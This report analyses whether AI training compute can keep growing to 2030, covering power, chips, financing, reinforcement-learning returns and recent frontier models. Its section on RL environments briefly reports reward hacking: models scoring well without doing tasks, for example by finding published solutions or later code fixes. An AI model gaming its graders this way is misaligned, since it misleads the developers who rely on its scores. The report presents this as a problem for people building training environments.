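American data centres had a peak capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the leading company would have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run. The run would then have 26% of the AI capacity, or about 8 GW, slightly more than it would need.

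| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | nine months of training at most | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

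Latency limits training because each update to a model's parameters must finish before the next begins, and each update requires signals to pass through every layer in turn. Developers can process more tokens per update, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens help very little. The latency limit is still far away. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the range for power across several sites is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so power largely determines the overall result.

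Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar conclusion. It expected the largest models of 2030 to need about 10^29 FLOP, a cluster costing $200 billion and about 10 GW of power. It named investment as a key uncertainty, since companies will keep spending only if they expect better models to pay for themselves. In its review of the year, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that each potential bottleneck could probably be overcome.

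The forecasts of supply have held up well so far. The 2024 study forecast that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that the speed of new chips would grow by 44% a year. Together, these rates would multiply the computing power of new chips by 1.9 to 2.9 each year, and Epoch AI measures a factor of 2.5. The study also predicted sites of at least 1 GW by 2030, and Epoch AI lists one of 1.1 GW, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

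Training runs seem to be behind forecast. Fourfold growth from 2024 implies a run of about 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, but the largest known run is still Grok 4's from July 2025, which was half that size. Larger runs are already possible, since SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, enough to perform six times Grok 4's training compute in two months at 40% utilisation. A company may have done a larger run in secret, or companies may prefer to use their chips for other things.

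### How long a run should last

A developer can get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer, but waiting has a cost. Suppose the release date is fixed. Starting earlier allows more training, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate of g a year, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

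This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, the best length would be under five months. The argument weakens if developers can add new chips or adopt new methods partway through a run, and Epoch AI thinks adding chips is possible.

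Longer training runs accounted for about a third of past growth in training compute. Epoch AI expected runs to reach their maximum length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped lengthening 1.4-fold a year, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

Training runs may have already stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. A developer short of chips could therefore train for about four times as long before reaching the limit. But if runs stay short, the 2024 power forecast is too optimistic, because it is based on runs tripling in length. If they don't, the run described in the forecast would need about 17 GW instead of 6 GW, which is twice the expected supply.

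### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the manufacturer joins in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that packaging and memory were the main limits on output. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, needed only about 5% of the relevant production capacity to make the processors for that year's H100s.

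The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth is also uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of Google's TPUs shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

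The slower growth since 2023 probably reflects limited manufacturing capacity more than weak demand. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes demand as still exceeding supply in November 2026, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year.

Memory makers have met some of the demand by switching production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. According to the 2024 study, this accounted for much of the two- to threefold rise in high-bandwidth memory expected between 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers can convert only a limited amount of ordinary production, so later growth depends more on new factories. The study cites one analyst firm's forecast that output of high-bandwidth memory would grow by 45% a year until 2028. If that is right and computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the amount of computing power per unit of memory will have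 to rise about 1.7-fold each year.

### Power and places to build

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas power stations would add about 20% to the cost of a set of H100s. This would rise to about 40% by 2030, because the price of computation is falling faster than the amount of energy it requires.

The difficulty is getting power in time. In the United States, new transmission lines typically take about ten years, power stations have waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and large transformers can take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, so developers sometimes generate electricity on site.

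Companies have nevertheless built quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

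Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would eventually need more chips than the largest site has, unless it lasted longer. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, so the size of a single site need not stop growth. The distance between sites isn't a serious obstacle either. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, they could exchange results about 240 million times in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

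Local opposition could become a bigger obstacle to building data centres. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. This count doesn't show how much capacity the votes will prevent, or how much of that capacity companies can build elsewhere.

### The gap between training and chip supply

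If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip capacity 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while the run was under way. As a rough check, the largest site in February 2025, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, or about 3% of all the AI chips sold by then.

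The table starts from 2.5% in 2025 and keeps the length of runs constant.

| Year | Share if training compute grows fourfold a year | Share if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2026 | 4% | 5% |
| 2027 | 6% | 10% |
| 2028 | 10% | 20% |
| 2029 | 16% | 40% |
| 2030 | 26% | 80% |
| 2031 | 42% | more than 100% |

In Epoch AI's 2024 study, the central estimate of the share of the world's AI chips that one run could get was 26%, and the top of the range was 40%. With fivefold growth, one run would pass 26% between 2028 and 2029, reach 40% in 2029, and need every AI chip in the world by early 2031. With fourfold growth, it would not reach 26% until 2030. The claim that scaling can continue to 2030 therefore barely holds for fourfold growth and fails for fivefold growth unless runs get longer. At the fivefold rate, each doubling in run length would push these dates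 back by a year.

Even the 26% figure is generous, because it assumes that one company has a third of the capacity and uses 80% of that for a single run. Epoch AI estimated in a May 2026 article on frontier laboratories that OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, for all purposes, at the end of 2025. In a separate study of power, Epoch AI found that AI's electricity demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If a company had a third of the world's chips and used a third of those for one run, the run would use 11% of the world's chips. Fivefold growth would pass that level soon after 2027, and fourfold growth soon after 2028.

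Inference uses the same chips as training. *AI in 2030* argues that it won't crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same result. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's capacity was falling behind demand, leaving paying customers with outages and usage limits. A company in that position has a strong reason to postpone a huge training run.

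The table assumes that training compute stayed on trend after 2025, which the public record doesn't confirm. Repeating Grok 4's run in two months would take about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half a percent of the chips likely to exist by the end of 2026. If Grok 4's run is still the largest, the largest run's share of chips has shrunk instead of doubling. Fivefold growth could then resume and continue for nearly six years before that share reached 26%. The arithmetic therefore limits how long rapid growth can last once it starts, but the date it must end depends on the size of the largest run today, which companies keep secret.

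The same limit applies to companies as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

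### Whether spending can keep multiplying

Once the leading companies have most of the chips, continued growth in computing capacity depends on total spending. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold each year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year for capacity to grow fourfold. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would then reach about $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers growth like this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the whole economy.

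The companies building these clusters already have little spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. *AI in 2030* also seems to underestimate the cost of its largest cluster. New Carlisle cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. At those prices, a 10 GW cluster would cost between $320 billion and $500 billion, rather than the paper's $200 billion.

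Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion in debt for Google's TPU systems and $15.2 billion for five data centres, which together nearly match that sum.

Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. Only $4.5 billion of the total had no such backing. Investors charged 8.5% interest on that part, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part, which also has first claim on repayment. This is good evidence that a fast-growing company can borrow several times its revenue when its suppliers share the risk. It doesn't show that lenders would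 finance commitments ten times larger, or that Google and Broadcom would guarantee them.

Beyond that programme, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. OpenAI's revenue had tripled in a year to an annual rate of more than $40 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

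It is still unclear whether the spending will pay off. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel, which Stanford asks to assess AI every five years, found in November 2026 that AI's economic impact did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Loans already arranged will pay for the current round of building, but lenders may want better returns before they finance a much larger one.

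### When growth might slow

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argued that growth in compute would slow even if investors remained willing to fund it. Returns are too uncertain for anyone to commit a thousand times as much money at once, so investors will increase spending about tenfold at a time and wait to see whether each increase pays off. Larger increases take longer to carry out. A company can rent chips worth under $30 million almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one or two years, and a $300 billion investment may require a new chip factory, which takes four or five years.

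The article estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. This estimate is rough, and a later passage implies eight months instead of a year.

The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. The article started from OpenAI's compute spending growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, but by November Epoch AI estimated a factor of three for OpenAI and four for Anthropic. The article also expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, later than currently scheduled. Still, its argument is mainly about investments much larger than companies have made so far, so two years of fast growth don't refute it.

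Other forecasts put the slowdown around the end of the decade. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that investment in compute can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that an increase that once took six years would take 20 to 25. Growth of fivefold a year would fall to 1.5 to 1.7 times a year, little more than better chips would provide if budgets stopped growing.

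These forecasts are compatible with Epoch AI's more optimistic ones, which estimate what is physically possible by 2030. Chip output and construction have so far stayed close to what Epoch's forecasts require. The case for an earlier slowdown is stronger for the fivefold trend, which would use up the spare chips before 2030 unless companies spent far more. Computing power would still grow during a slowdown, because companies with constant budgets would keep adding chips to the ones they have, and each new generation would do more for the same price.

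## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Slower growth in compute would matter less if developers found better ways to use it. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published charts showing that the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer. The debate about diminishing returns, which had mostly been about pre-training, is now also about whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can sustain progress. They have probably helped so far, since the pace of improvement nearly doubled around the time reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

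### How extra compute improves answers

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning starts with a pre-trained model and a set of tasks that a program can grade. The model attempts each task several times, often 16, and the grader typically gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm weights each attempt by its score minus the task's average, which makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the compute spent on those attempts.

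Pre-training gives the model feedback on every token, whereas an RL attempt can run to thousands of tokens and receive a single score. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. But RL rewards success instead of imitation, so a model can find methods that were not in its training text.

At inference, each step that a reasoning model writes becomes input for the next. The model can split up a problem, check a result or abandon a bad approach, but twice as many tokens take at least twice the compute. A developer can also run several attempts in parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is:

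pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 96% chance in 64. The extra attempts help a user only if someone or something can recognise the right answer, which is easier for a program with tests than for an essay.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team, mostly from Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

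R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, and C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. For their best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one set of experiments, which gives:

| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
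| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

In "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs", a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. DeepSeek had used a similar total, about 100,000 GPU-hours on slower chips, for RL on R1-Zero. That RL compute was equal to 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute.

Some choices raised the ceiling on performance. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a different loss function also helped. Larger batches and a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to better final results. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise the scores, mainly changed how quickly the model approached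 its ceiling.

This division isn't exact. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from ScaleRL, even removing the precision fix or the loss function hardly changed the ceiling. Identical runs differed by about two percentage points. The ceiling also applies only to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, so a developer who reaches it can still move to a larger model or harder tasks.

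### Experiments since then

The ceiling is hard to see in shorter runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. They then extended two runs to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. This extension is too small to show which law would hold over the much larger increases companies are considering.

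Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear gains on training tasks and steady improvement on tasks the model had not seen. It plots these results against training steps, but a step takes more compute if the model's answers get longer.

RL can also scale predictably outside language. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two video-game environments and predicted performance with up to 100 times as much compute. The average game score was too uneven to extrapolate, so they used an Elo rating, which compares agents by how often one outscores another on the same levels. In the game Craftax, tenfold compute added about 224 points, which on the usual Elo scale means outscoring the agent trained with less compute nearly four times in five. But the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute,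 and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how RL depends on pre-training. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those pre-trained on more games also improved faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

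The fitted law also gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. RL's best share rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is optimal to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is optimal. If that pattern holds for frontier models, developers should give RL a larger share of compute as budgets grow, but they can't neglect pre-training, because weaker pre-training also reduces the return to RL.

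### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, pre-training limits what RL can achieve. Researchers test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. Suppose it solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt, called pass@1, is 1%, but with 1,024 attempts at each it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@1,024 is close to 100%. If RL raises the success rate to 60% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 30% while pass@1,024 falls to 50%.

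Cheng and colleagues often found this combination, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL instead raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1,024, from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies the model used on 240 questions before and after RL. The average number per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at that question. The original model might still have produced those strategies with more attempts.

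Shen and colleagues could examine the effects of RL more closely because their models assign a probability to every legal chess move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely. So RL does more than reinforce moves that were already likely, although pass@16 barely improved for the larger models. Meta reports that pass@16 rose for Muse Spark, but gives this result only for problems used in training.

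### The gain from early reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, centred on about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

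One comparison tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning by testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Training and longer reasoning each contributed about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, so if the total gain was tenfold, each contributed roughly a factor of three. This split probably overstates the effect of training, because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even without extended thinking. The comparison also assumes that the two models differ only in Claude 3.7's reasoning training.

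About a tenth of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Reasoning helped little on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to grade, which favours reasoning models, so the average gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

### Ord's calculation

Ord argues that RL scales much worse than inference. Each of OpenAI's two o1 charts covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about 16 points. A 60-point gain from RL would therefore take nearly four tenfold increases, so Ord treats a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute as equivalent to a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later OpenAI chart shows a similar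 slope for RL, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

To compare this with pre-training, Ord uses estimates that 100 times as much training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Matching one of those jumps would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or about a million times as much RL compute.

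RL still gave a good return on compute at first because developers used so little RL. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL changes total training compute.

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pre-training | Change in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI was already using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. A further millionfold increase in RL compute would take more than 10^32 FLOP, over a thousand times the largest run that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase at the other leading companies. He thought that after that, compute would improve models mainly through longer reasoning. He says longer reasoning had already provided most of the gain from the first reasoning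 models.

The comparison with inference is plausible but rests mostly on one benchmark and one company, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. The millionfold figure is much weaker because it combines two rough conversions, and a small error in either changes the answer by a large factor.

### Replies to Ord

One commenter in the forum discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale* objected that longer reasoning eventually stops helping and that RL raises the level at which this happens. On this view, GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it reasoned. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that a company then has to pay for that reasoning as well as for the RL. He was therefore arguing against the expectation that RL will make models better without making them more expensive to run, while conceding that longer reasoning can't simply replace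 RL.

A commenter whom Ord calls Jacob found a gap in the explanation. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pre-training, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply on a logarithmic scale. A shallower slope requires efficiency to fall during training. Longer answers could cause this. In DeepSeek's R1 training, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so total compute grew as the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope.

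Developers can partly control how long a model reasons. Meta penalised long reasoning when it trained Muse Spark. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again.

Jacob also suspected that developers had increased RL compute faster than the supply of good tasks, causing models to overfit. If so, better tasks would improve the slope. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pre-training for the same improvement, whereas Ord's figures imply three times as many. Under Jacob's guess, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, instead of a million times.

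Another commenter argued that RL teaches skills that ordinary text can't, so it could make sense for a company to devote most of its compute to RL even if pre-training were more efficient at improving the skills that both teach. The chess experiments also count against Ord's argument. If RL scaled much worse than pre-training, its optimal share of compute should shrink as budgets grow, but Shen and colleagues found that it rose. Their models were tiny and chess is unusually easy to grade, so this is only modest evidence about frontier models.

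Three months after Ord's essay, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the consultancy SemiAnalysis took the opposite view, writing in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains were coming from increases in RL compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had already concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. Developers' spending shows that they expect good returns, but it does not show whether RL, better tasks or longer reasoning produced the gains so far.

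### Tasks as training data

Pre-training uses text that people wrote for other reasons, but somebody has to build the tasks for most RL. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, January 2026) reports on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that supply them.

An environment determines what the model can do and what happens as a result. A task adds an instruction and a grader. One environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests. Another environment might imitate a spreadsheet program, where the grader compares the finished table with a reference answer. Training on mathematics requires little more than problems and answers, but interviewees said that its benefits transfer less well to other work. Coding remained a major source of demand, and demand for office workflows, such as filing expenses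 or updating customer records, was growing significantly.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. If all $1 billion went to tasks at $2,000 each, and none to the environments themselves, it would buy 500,000 tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of compute to train on each task, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more in compute than it cost to buy.

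The most common worry among interviewees was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. It might search for the published solution, or look through a software project's later versions for the fix. Builders of training environments often need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Other environments fail because they are buggy imitations of real websites. Some work is also hard to grade. For example, a program can pass every test and still be badly designed.

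Tasks must also be hard enough for the model to learn from, but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. At 2%, a set of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, so the model would learn nothing from nearly three-quarters of such sets. Developers can use 64 or 128 attempts instead, which takes more compute. They may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so they need a steady supply of harder ones.

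Money is not the main constraint, since even $1 billion is small next to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research compute in 2026. Interviewees said the harder part was supervising the experts who write tasks, which meant checking their work and making sure they weren't just using chatbots. Some interviewees sell environments and benefit if buyers think good ones are scarce. But developers seem to want variety as well as compute. Meta increased both for a coding-focused update to its model in August 2026, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

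### Paying once or paying for every answer

A company pays for pre-training and RL once per model and can spread the cost over all its users. It pays for longer reasoning each time the model answers, so additional customers increase its costs as well as its revenue.

RL stays attractive for longer than its poor scaling suggests, because a company pays for the training once but pays for longer reasoning every time the model is used. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a training run, split equally between pre-training and RL, and $8 billion a year on inference. Those figures are close to Bengio and colleagues' estimate for a frontier run and OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. By Ord's estimate, ten times as much RL gives about the same improvement as three times as much reasoning. The extra RL would cost $2.25 billion once, while tripling all inference would cost an extra $16 billion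 every year. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost another $22.5 billion, and by then longer reasoning might be the better choice. This calculation leaves out the cost of experiments and new tasks, but it suggests that a company with many users could justify one large increase in RL even after RL compute has caught up with pre-training.

Ord doubts that customers will pay for much longer reasoning. Many consumers pay a little under $1 a day for AI, and he thinks about $10 a day is the most that is realistic soon. That allows one tenfold increase in compute per query. After that, reasoning could grow only as fast as the cost of a token falls, which he puts at about threefold a year. He estimates that matching one of the old GPT jumps would require a thousandfold increase, which would take about four years. A commenter replied that models able to complete longer tasks would be worth much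 more to customers. That seems more likely for software companies than for people paying $20 a month.

Falling prices also make today's expensive reasoning affordable later. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of recent benchmark progress required costlier models. If the price of a given score keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a result that costs 30 times too much becomes affordable in about one and a half to two years. Laboratories also reuse successful attempts from RL environments as examples in later training, according to Barber and Denain, so a model may learn to solve in a few steps what an earlier one solved only after a long search.

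## What successive frontier models show, 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning gave developers an alternative to larger pre-training runs. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5 in 2025, and in 2026 the leading companies seem to have returned to larger runs. Each release provides some evidence of whether more pre-training still improves models, but the effect is hard to isolate because size, data, methods and post-training usually change together and developers seldom disclose how much compute they used.

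GPT-4.5 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the system card it published with the model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x." OpenAI later deleted the line, which is quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet*. If OpenAI meant training efficiency, and the model also used about ten times GPT-4's physical compute, then its effective compute was roughly 100 times GPT-4's, with better methods and more chips contributing equally. The Algorithmic Bridge took the phrase to mean the cost of running the model, and wondered why the price was then 10 to 25 times higher.

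### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In November 2024, press reports claimed that AI companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pre-training runs to justify continuing at the same pace. The AI news site Transformer recalled a year later that headlines had declared scaling dead.

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the reports. OpenAI called it its largest model, but wrote in the first version of the system card that it was "not a frontier model", a phrase the company later removed. It had broader knowledge and wrote better than earlier OpenAI models, but scored lower on benchmarks than models released months before.

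Some of those competitors were reasoning models, so their scores reflected a kind of post-training that GPT-4.5 had not had. The comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet reflects worse on GPT-4.5, because Sonnet was not a reasoning model either and was probably much smaller. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse than Sonnet at coding. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training either, since Anthropic had its own data and post-training methods.

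GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Anson Ho's comparison implies that it used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which would be about 10^26 FLOP. Another hundredfold jump, like those between earlier GPT generations, would have required about 10^27 FLOP.

Several publications took GPT-5 as a sign that AI progress was slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that they compared it with rival models only a few months old, whereas people had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, which was 34 months older. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. This is good evidence against the claim that AI had stopped improving, but it doesn't show that pre-training caused the improvement.

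### Two explanations for the smaller run

One explanation is that more pre-training had stopped producing worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 supports this view, as does Grok 4, which Transformer reported was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. However, Grok 4 is a weak test of pre-training because xAI seems to have used about half of its compute for reinforcement learning. Andrew Lohn, co-author of CSET's 2022 forecast, suggested that xAI had tried to make up for weaker algorithms with money.

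The other explanation is that OpenAI did not have enough hardware, and that post-training could improve its models with less compute in the meantime. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would occupy at least 200,000 of them for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, which would have left 280,000 chips for everything else. During the run, at most 80,000 of those would have been available for experiments and other training. You said that committing so many chips to one run "would be pretty irresponsible."

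A hundredfold increase every two years would also have been hard to sustain, because it requires a company to increase its compute tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. Over three years, the same increase requires growth of about 4.6-fold a year, close to the long-run trend in training compute. On that schedule, a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute was due in March 2026, so it was not yet late when GPT-5 came out.

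Post-training was attractive because developers had used so little reinforcement learning that large increases were still cheap. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pre-training was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning had been used up. On Epoch AI's capability index, the top score among reasoning models rose about 7 points in eight months, from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5. Non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year.

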